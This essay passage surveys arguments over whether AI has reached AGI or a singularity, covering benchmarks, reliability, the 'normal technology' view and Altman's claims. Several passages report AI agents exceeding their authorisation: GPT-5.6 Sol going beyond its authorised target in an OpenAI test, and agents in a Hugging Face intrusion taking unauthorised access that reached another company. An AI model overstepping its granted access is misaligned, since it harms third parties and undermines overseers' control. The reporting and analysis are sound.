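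Some researchers expect a solution soon. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying one in 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said the problem might be easier than it looked. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, though he has an interest in the answer because he has founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still maintains that models are less productive at work because they lack certain learning abilities, but he also expects superintelligence by 2030. Someone can therefore fully accept Karpathy's criticism and still disagree with Riemer and Peter about where the technology is going.

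### Goals, bodies and the missing ladder

Riemer and Peter's remaining arguments concern what intelligence is. An agent's goal, they write, is a piece of text outside the model, which the surrounding program feeds back in at every step. Without that program, the model does nothing. Human goals come from the need to eat, sleep and belong. Because the two kinds of intelligence have such different origins, they argue, no single scale measures both, and it makes no sense to speak of one surpassing the other. For example, AI drafts a contract better than nearly anyone but fails at things any child can do.

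They are right that no neutral score ranks such mixed abilities. Suppose a machine gets 9 out of 10 for drafting contracts and 2 for tying shoelaces, while a person gets 6 and 9. The person wins by 7.5 to 5.5 if the two skills count equally, but the machine wins by 8.3 to 6.3 if contracts count for nine tenths of the total. A machine with scores of 9 and 10 would win under any weighting. Good's definition describes this kind of machine, since it requires surpassing people in every intellectual activity. The argument therefore shows that nobody can rank today's uneven machines against people overall, but not that a machine could never surpass people.

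Riemer and Peter could reply that intelligence means more than performing well, and that a system with no body and no stake in the world isn't intelligent, however high its scores. That may be a good account of what the word means. But Karnofsky's jobs test measures only whether a system can do the work at about the cost of employing people. On that test, lacking a body counts against a system only in jobs that need one, such as nursing, and not in jobs like bookkeeping.

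It is also unclear how much follows from people supplying the goals, because a goal leaves open how a system will pursue it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public version's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while the company's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Riemer and Peter describe the original incident as a model optimising for the test it had been given, in a sandbox with a hole in it, and they blame OpenAI's engineering. They may well be right about who is to blame, but Sol's behaviour shows that a goal supplied by people can still lead a system to do things nobody asked for.

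### Predicting what an action will do

LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on neural networks. In a lecture on 1 April 2026, covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he argued that an agent that can't predict the results of its actions will choose them badly and possibly dangerously. To predict them, it needs a "world model", which works out how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. He said almost no current agent has one, because training on text doesn't produce it. He concluded that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, and said the assumption that they will, which underlies hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, is "complete BS".

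LeCun's alternative is to train systems on video, audio, scientific measurements and other noisy data. His own company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to do this, so he too has a financial interest in the dispute. In a 2022 essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning, he ruled out any system trained on language alone. Developers have since added pictures, sound and much reinforcement learning, so the essay's claim no longer covers the flagship products. In *AI for the Real World*, he makes a broader claim to Gamble, about systems trained to predict any sequence of discrete tokens. He accepts that these systems are useful and have a market.

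This view rests on the disputed premise that predicting text can't produce a world model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that it does, because predicting the next word very well requires some understanding of the people and events the words describe. In about 2021, Carlini was fairly certain of the opposite and expected language models to remain simple statistical predictors that became incoherent after a few paragraphs. He later wrote that they had far exceeded any limit he might have set.

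### What the ARC puzzles test

Puzzles with hidden rules partly test LeCun's premise, because solving them means working out what each move does. The best known are the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that every closed shape takes the colour of the nearest dot. The third version, which came out in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, find out what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

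The designers aim for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). For a while, the scores seemed to confirm that language models lacked something basic. In 2025 The Decoder reported that GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 scored 0 per cent on the second version and that OpenAI's o3 scored only 1 to 2 per cent, though its official score that May was 3.0 per cent. Chollet wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". Scores have since risen very fast.

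| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement program by the company Poetiq | Late 2025 | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
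| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, harness with OpenAI's own memory features | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% |

The two late-2025 figures come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and the Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The 95.0 per cent figure is from OpenAI's own table. The launch score of 0.50 per cent appears in a revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games. The best score first reported was 0.37 per cent.

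The two versions use different scales. An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a person. At the launch, that person was the second-best of ten first-time players of a game, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The scoring program divides the person's number of actions by the system's and squares the result. If the person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system gets 25 per cent for that level. If it needs 100, it gets 1 per cent. Squaring penalises trial and error heavily, so a system can complete levels and still score near zero.

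ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, needed fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the median person who finished the level, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports that it was wrong to expect people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games.

Astra's notes also bear on LeCun's premise. Astra invented a compact notation for where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make in what order. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it tackled a maze with moving guards by writing one program to model the patrols and another to compare the predictions with what happened. This is very close to what LeCun means by a world model. But the games are small and follow fixed rules, with no noise or physics, so they leave his claim about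 the physical world largely untested.

Chollet's remark about a plateau is harder to judge because he was speaking of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the progress since then may have come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason at length. If so, he could be right about pretraining, but it would be wrong to conclude, as many people would, that language models had stopped getting better at unfamiliar problems.

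### Why a high score does not establish generality

Critics who relied on low ARC-AGI-3 scores have lost that reason for saying AGI is absent, but that isn't a reason to say it is here. ARC Prize said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and no collection of small games covers that. Before anyone had solved the test, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on it, explained that it could show that AGI hadn't arrived but not that it had, as quoted in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*.

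Preparation may account for some of Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format had become public, and could have trained it on similar games without using the real ones. The Decoder compares the result with Opus 5's score on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. The model scored 43.4, about the same as two rival models, and had improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on that genre of puzzle, though his test can't establish what data Anthropic used.

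The software around a model, or harness, also affects its score. Researchers working with Duke University gave Opus 4.6 a harness hand-built for one game, and it scored 97.1 per cent on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one. More general features can also change the result greatly. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the one behind Astra's 99.9 per cent also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in that harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one.

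The case that critics had built on low scores is also weaker because at least some of the apparent lack of ability came from the harness, which left the model without a memory of its reasoning. Alberto found it remarkable in July 2026 that a model able to work on open mathematical problems solved fewer than one in ten games that ordinary people find fairly easy. But the official harness had been discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol scored 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's account, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), reports a threefold gain, but 7.8 to 38.3 is nearly fivefold, so the two scores may come from different sets of games. Chollet accepted general settings of this kind as fair if any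 customer can use them and the tester reports them clearly.

### Uneven ability and unreliable work

Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the general reason for caution in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). When a person is good at one thing, we can usually infer that they will be good at similar things, and exams rely on this inference. Language models' ability is "jagged", meaning they can be excellent on one problem and surprisingly poor on a closely related one. A model's exam results therefore don't show that it has the broader ability that the same results would indicate in a person.

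One of Mitchell's examples is a school problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count, but a solver who takes the last detail for an instruction subtracts five and gets 185. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant details like this to standard problems, every model they tested did substantially worse. She also mentions that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests it had already seen the earlier ones. In another case, a network for diagnosing skin lesions had learned to associate malignancy with rulers, which doctors often include in photographs of malignant lesions.

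These examples concern older systems, and some current models would probably answer the kiwi question correctly. The Witness results are better evidence that unevenness persists because they come from a flagship model of July 2026, though from one person's benchmark. Mitchell's reasoning would still apply if models improved greatly, because benchmarks mostly report the share of questions a model gets right, which is weak evidence of how well it would answer reworded versions.

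Unevenness matters most in long tasks. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 99 per cent of the time, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the job, it will finish about 60 per cent of its jobs correctly. At 99.9 per cent per step it will finish about 95 per cent. An error rate that nobody would notice in a chatbot can therefore make an agent useless for unsupervised work. An agent does much better if it notices and corrects its own mistakes, but Karpathy found in January 2026 that coding agents often didn't. They made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, or wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* quotes his advice to "watch them like a hawk" on code that matters.

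Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, looks for the same weakness in hiring. His *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, published shortly after Altman's interview, describes employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. He argues that this wouldn't happen if the systems were as capable as their makers suggest. The evidence is indirect, because the Wall Street Journal report he quotes attributes the rehiring to the cost of AI as well as its limitations, and even a reliable system can be too expensive.

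### Whether models can find anything new

In March 2025 Carlini listed several limits that people might still believe language models have, and thought most of these beliefs were already partly wrong. The model o3 had solved puzzles from the first ARC test with fewer than four examples, which counted against the belief that language models cannot learn from a handful. Models trained on chess games by weak players had outdone their training data by playing better than any of those players. Models could also reason beyond a fixed number of steps by writing out as many intermediate steps as a problem required. The last supposed limit was that they could not produce new knowledge, which Carlini found hard even to state, since most new ideas apply old ones to a different problem.

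Mathematics gives the clearest test, because a problem is open until someone publishes a solution, and others can check that solution. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved several long-standing problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that in any network that stays connected when any single link is cut, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice.

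A company's list of successes doesn't reveal how often its models failed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, counted both successes and failures in its FrontierMath Erdős run, on problems of the kind posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Within a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of 68 problems that human mathematicians had not solved. If the two solutions are correct and nobody had published them before, they refute the claim that language models can find nothing new. The 66 failures show that such finds are still rare at that budget, though a larger one might change the rate.

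In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it hasn't released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Passing this check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The collection was therefore unverified when it appeared, and the number of manuscripts doesn't measure how many discoveries the model made. Karpathy expects mathematicians to be poring over it "for a while", according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*.

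### Limits that remain

The claims that held up worst were predictions about what language models would fail to do. Within about a year and a half, the models went from solving almost none of ARC-AGI-2 to solving nearly all of it, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to well over half in six months. In October 2025 Karpathy said that agents "just don't work". In November he did 80 per cent of his programming by hand, but by December he was leaving 80 per cent of it to agents.

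Claims about how the systems are built have held up much better. The weights of commercial models still don't change during use, and nobody has shown publicly that a flagship model can learn a job over months as an employee does. Flagship models' abilities are still uneven, and success in small games with fixed rules is a long way from competence in the physical world. LeCun doesn't expect human-level machines within five years. He thinks that, at best, people might be convinced by then that they are on a good path.

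The failed predictions also don't show that language models have no limit. Carlini compares the question to reaching the moon by building ever taller towers. Physics explains why towers won't get there. No comparable law applies to language models, but he still believes that something fundamental will eventually slow them down. He has no idea what it will be. Data, computing power or money could run out first. He advises people who believe in a particular limit to name it in advance and to change their minds if a model crosses it.

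Marcus did something like this when he listed ten tasks that an AI as good as the best human experts should be able to do. He drew up the list for a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, about eighteen months before Altman's remark. The singularity is supposed to lie beyond that level, so in his view it can't have arrived while most of the list is undone. By his count, current systems can do no more than two of the ten. The standard is very high, and a system could transform the economy after managing only half of the tasks, but the standard matches Good's.

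## The view that AI is powerful but will change society slowly

Marcus's argument depends on tasks that machines still can't do. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a singularity without assuming that the models are weak. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new ability changes society only after people have built products on it, learned to use them and reorganised their work. They expect this to take decades even if the models keep improving quickly.

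The view is less mild than the word "normal" suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) called AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. That would meet Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI, which sets no time limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that escapes human control and remakes the world within a few years.

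### Four stages with four speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from laboratory to economy into four stages. Researchers develop new methods, such as language models; companies turn them into products; people and firms begin to use the products (early adoption); and organisations and sometimes laws change to suit the technology (adaptation). In programming, coding agents are the product, and engineers are now learning disciplined ways to use them. Narayanan thinks adaptation has not really started even there. He speculates that it might eventually mean that each team has its own custom software and few software companies remain.

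New methods can come slowly because researchers concentrate on popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades and has relied on one design, the transformer, for most of the last ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans's analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on this limit, though, and say their argument holds however fast methods improve.

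Products take longer because many of them have to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving gave better data. But this took over two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers could expand testing only a little each round. An agent that books travel can do less damage, but its errors still harm customers while it learns. Much of a firm's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process at each firm.

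Good test results can hide the problem. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having already made the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Experiences like this help explain why most organisations still used decades-old statistical methods for the about 50 kinds of decision about individuals that Narayanan and Kapoor examined, such as insurance and criminal risk.

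Early adoption depends on habits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI made ChatGPT switch models automatically, so a company can sometimes remove the delay that habits cause by redesigning its product.

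A product redesign can't do the same for adaptation, which often requires many parties to agree. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the harm the delay causes.

### How factories took up electricity

The main historical evidence for slow adaptation comes from factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, and gears and belts carried its power to the machines, which had to stand where the belts could reach them. When electricity became available, owners replaced the steam engine with electric power but left everything else alone, and they gained little. The economic historian Paul David found that the benefit barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station.

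Unlike earlier forms of power, electricity is easy to divide and move, but the old layout didn't take advantage of this. Once each machine could have its own motor, owners could arrange the floor in the order of production. This required different buildings and gave workers more autonomy, so firms had to hire and train them differently. No one knew the best arrangement in advance, and firms in many industries found it by experiment. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* puts the delay at about fifty years from the invention of the motor.

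Steam's gains also came slowly, partly for a simpler reason. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work IMF (2025) summarises, found that they came only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. If industries that produce 5 per cent of a country's output double their production over ten years while everything else stays the same, the whole economy grows by only about half a per cent a year. The change would still look revolutionary to people working in those industries, as it may to software engineers now.

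### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" hides the most important distinction, which is between a system's capability (what it can do) and its power (how far it can change the world around it). An AI might be able to run a firm's finances, but it can't move any money if the firm gives it read-only access to the accounts. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power whatever anyone does, and they try to make sure it uses that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent such a system from gaining power.

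They suggest controlling AI with methods from ordinary engineering. Firms can give a system only the access a task needs, keep its actions reversible, audit it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a preset limit. They don't recommend that a person approve every action, because people would soon approve actions without checking them, or the firm would lose business to a less careful competitor. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does, much as factory workers now supervise machines.

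Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence should be judged by comparing AI with people who use AI themselves, rather than with unaided people, as is usual. A modern person with modern tools would look superintelligent to someone from the distant past, though human biology has hardly changed. They concede that a person adds almost nothing to a good chess program, but they expect few real tasks to be like chess. In particular, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think an AI that talks people into giving £20 to charity would prove little about the second prediction, because people often do that anyway.

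Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on superintelligence because the measures it calls for conflict with those suited to a normal technology. Confining powerful models to a few closely watched laboratories makes sense if an uncontrollable machine is coming. But if AI is a normal technology, that policy concentrates wealth and power and leaves everyone else with weaker tools to defend against criminals who use AI. A compromise would not remove the conflict, so they favour resilience, which means preparing institutions to cope with surprises, and they prefer defences such as email filters and secure infrastructure to restrictions on the models.

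The Hugging Face intrusion challenges this part of their view because the agents took access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system would have to behave reliably in minor settings before anyone trusted it with important ones, so dangerous behaviour would lead to a redesign long before it mattered. In this case, the dangerous behaviour occurred during a test and still reached another company. They could fairly answer that better isolation and stronger defences are what they recommend. But the intrusion shows that AI systems can take power that no user has granted them, and can cause harm during development, before they are deployed.

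### Reasons the steps might go faster

Factories needed generators, wiring and motors to use electricity, whereas a firm can start using a new AI model on the day its developer releases it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that deployment is different from diffusion, which requires people to change how they work. Those early users were curious people trying something free, and two months was too short for anyone to have rearranged their work. In August 2024, two in five American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

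Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but in their guide they say that this was wrong. Buyers of personal computers had years to learn about the internet while prices fell, but people now have to decide about each new AI tool as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor still think that instant deployment has made diffusion only slightly faster, because it removes just one of the delays.

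The factory comparison weakens further if an AI can do a whole job. An electric motor replaced an engine, and the rest of the factory had to change around it. An AI that could do everything an accountant does at a screen could take over the accountant's inbox, programs and deadlines, and colleagues might carry on much as before. Narayanan answers that factory owners also hoped for a drop-in replacement and were disappointed. This is a good warning about today's agents, which are unreliable and don't know a firm's unwritten rules, but it doesn't apply to an AI that could do the whole job, because such an AI wouldn't have those faults.

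A related doubt is whether people whose work AI takes over will find other work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to move to tasks that remain hard to automate, as they have before. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, points out that when machines replaced physical labor, people turned to mental work, and it is unclear what they would turn to next. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest supervising AI, but that works only while people are better at it than another AI would be.

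AI might also remove some of the obstacles to its own adoption. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether their argument still holds if AI reduces the organisational bottlenecks it relies on. Agents can plausibly write the code that connects a model to an old database, or train staff to use the model. They can do much less to get a law amended or settle a dispute between two departments over control of a budget. Narayanan and Kapoor add that competition can absorb the gains. For example, if AI makes lawsuits cheaper to file, people file more of them and lawyers end up with more work.

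All of these obstacles are weaker inside an AI laboratory. It has the computers and the code, its staff know the models well, and it needs no customer's permission to automate its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that automating research might greatly accelerate the first of their four stages. They deny that it would speed up the others, since a better model can't shorten the 10 to 15 years that a new medical treatment often spends in clinical trials. They are least sure of this part of their argument. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

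### Common ground with the authors of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows, two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared. In a long reply to the essay, Alexander was surprised that it barely discussed recursive self-improvement, which he considered the crux. He also argued that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor thought he had missed their point, because they attribute human ability to tools and training. They declined to answer him point by point.

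At a workshop in July 2025, members of both groups spent two days looking for a strongly held disagreement about the near future and found none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which they published that November. In it, they say their dispute centres on what they call strong AGI, meaning systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Until such systems exist, both groups expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology, with industries handing over tasks gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

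Both groups thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, even on ARC-AGI-3, so GPT-6 Astra's results on that test fit both views. Neither group would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book a flight to London and report success. Both groups also favoured independent audits, whistleblower protections and government scrutiny of any rapid progress companies kept secret. They agreed that no current AI should control critical systems on its own.

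One of their shared expectations, that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks doubtful. If Epoch AI's two Erdős solutions hold up, the expectation had begun to fail by 2026, provided that mathematics counts as science and that solving problems chosen by people counts as independent discovery.

The two sides disagree about what will happen after the next few years. Kokotajlo and his co-authors treat some benchmarks of AI research as important evidence of how close AI is to automating that research, and think full automation would dramatically accelerate progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even superhuman scores on programming benchmarks wouldn't mean AI could replace software engineers, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a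 laboratory, because they think it has to learn through contact with the real world.

The statement names no single result that would change the *AI 2027* group's minds. By the group's own reasoning, though, it would count heavily against their view if AI took over AI research completely and progress still stayed gradual because real-world data was scarce. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's median forecasts for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. By November 2025, they had moved these to 2030, 2035 and 2033, because of both events and changes to their forecasting model. The two groups said they were working together on measurements that could show early which of their two predicted futures was happening.

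### What Narayanan and Kapoor say about agents now

Narayanan presented the beginnings of such a measurement in a July 2026 keynote. He, Kapoor and colleagues had tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically over that period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Their reliability score reflects whether an agent gives the same result each time, whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether it can tell if it succeeded, and how much damage it does when it fails.

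Ordinary benchmarks don't measure the first of these. Suppose two agents both score 70 per cent. One always succeeds on seven tasks out of ten and always fails on the other three, so a firm can safely give it the seven. The other has a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task. It will get the same task right five times in a row only about 17 per cent of the time, so a firm can't leave it unsupervised on anything important. The measurements predate Astra, so they don't settle how reliable the newest agents are.

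Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without supervision. He expects agents that work alongside people to succeed more often than agents meant to replace them.

His second explanation, specific to programming, is that writing and debugging code made up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work even before agents arrived. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what is released. If agents did that third instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer would get 1.5 times as much done. For a tenfold increase, agents would also have to take over most of the deciding and checking. Narayanan and Kapoor take the same position in the titles of two essays listed in *At a glance*, their list of main essays: "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't", from June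 2026, and "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", from August.

Better models have led Narayanan to agree that AGI is already here, if the word means AI with the potential to transform the economy. He says the remaining barriers are outside the laboratory, and that people will remove them over a couple of decades even if the models never improve again. He counts reliability among those barriers. This is hard to reconcile with his own measurements, in which he treats reliability as partly a property of the model, and developers can presumably improve it by training.

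The core of the view hasn't changed, but its authors now state its limits more openly. The 2025 essay said its argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. In 2026 Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He also said that he isn't very worried about it, and that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

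The German commenter also asked what could refute the theory if fast and slow diffusion both count as normal. Narayanan and Kapoor invited the question by calling their thesis a weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. It is hard to imagine evidence against the statement that abilities must pass through products and organisations before they affect the economy. But the claim that adaptation takes decades could be refuted well before anyone builds strong AGI. If law firms, hospitals or software companies reorganised around agents within three or four years, and then produced far more with the same staff, the comparison with electricity would have proved misleading.

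## The view that the singularity framing is already warranted

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades. Several people who build AI expect it much sooner, and some say it has begun, but their claims differ greatly in strength. Altman said in July 2026 that we are in the singularity, while Hassabis placed us only in its foothills. Chan, Winter and colleagues were more cautious in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (28 September 2026). They think AI may soon set off an intelligence explosion, which they define as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress in AI into months or less. But they state that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to start one.

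The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Even so, two months after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the singularity was here, Pachocki was saying that a threshold lay ahead. The two statements are compatible only if Altman means something weaker by "singularity" than an intelligence explosion.

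Chan and colleagues need to show only that a runaway is possible and that AI is moving towards the point where one could start. Hassabis claims more, because describing the present as foothills implies that the singularity will follow. If progress levelled off in 2027, he would be wrong, but a runaway might still have been possible. Altman's claim is about the present, so anyone could check it today if he had said what would make it true.

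### Altman's smooth curve

Altman made his fullest case in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, a year before the podcast. He starts from how quickly people get used to new abilities. Once a model can write a beautiful paragraph, they ask when it will write a beautiful novel. He also says progress follows an exponential curve, which looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back. People living through enormous change should therefore expect life to feel fairly normal, and the fact that it does is no evidence that the change isn't happening.

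People might not notice a singularity, because they get used to new technology. But they also got used to aeroplanes and antibiotics, so their getting used to AI is not evidence that a singularity is happening.

Altman is right that the curve looks flat behind us and steep ahead, but an exponential curve looks that way from every point on it. If some measure of AI doubles every year, in five years it will be 32 times its present value, and five years ago it was about 3 per cent of it. Someone who drew the graph ten years ago would have seen the same shape. If that shape means we are in the singularity, people have been in it for as long as the curve has existed, and the word doesn't identify any particular time.

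A mathematical singularity requires each doubling to take less time than the last. If doublings take twelve months, then six, then three, and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity.

The image of an event horizon can fit a smooth curve, because someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing on crossing the horizon but could never come back. On this reading, Altman claims that the outcome is already settled, however ordinary life feels. That would be a strong claim, fairly close to what Vinge had in mind, but Altman offers little support for it. He writes that the least likely part of the work is done, and he describes several processes that could reinforce themselves: AI speeds up AI research, profits pay for more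 data centres, and robots build more robots. But a slump in investment could stop data centres from being built, and by his own account the robots don't exist yet.

Reporters have often taken Altman to mean more than he wrote. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, explained the horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and ABC News described the podcast remark similarly. Altman himself distinguishes using AI tools to help build better AI from a system rewriting its own code without people, and he calls the former "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, so a definition of self-improvement that includes this kind of tool use would put its start well before ChatGPT.

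Altman also writes that ChatGPT is in some sense more powerful than any human who has ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people rely on it. That reason is about how many people ChatGPT reaches, and it would apply equally to a popular search engine.

Altman's view is closer to Ray Kurzweil's than to Vinge's. Kurzweil, a futurist who helped to popularise the word "singularity" with a 2005 book, predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045, according to Fortune. Altman likewise writes of a merge that "happens slowly". But Kurzweil's dates put both human-level AI and the merge after 2026.

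Altman stays closer to the older meaning when he writes about what might happen. If AI let researchers do ten years of work in one year, or in a month, he says, the rate of progress would be quite different. Even the slower case is a tenfold speedup, which would bend his smooth curve sharply. The essay's forecast therefore keeps much of what Good and Vinge meant, though its description of the present uses a weaker meaning. Altman's near-term predictions were also fairly modest. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out novel insights, which the solved Erdős problems partly bear out, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027.

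### What Claude's share of the code means

AI companies can see better than anyone else whether their research is speeding up. Anthropic published some of its internal figures in June 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" far more strictly than Altman does, to mean that a system could design and develop its own successor entirely on its own. Anthropic says no such system exists yet and that one isn't inevitable.

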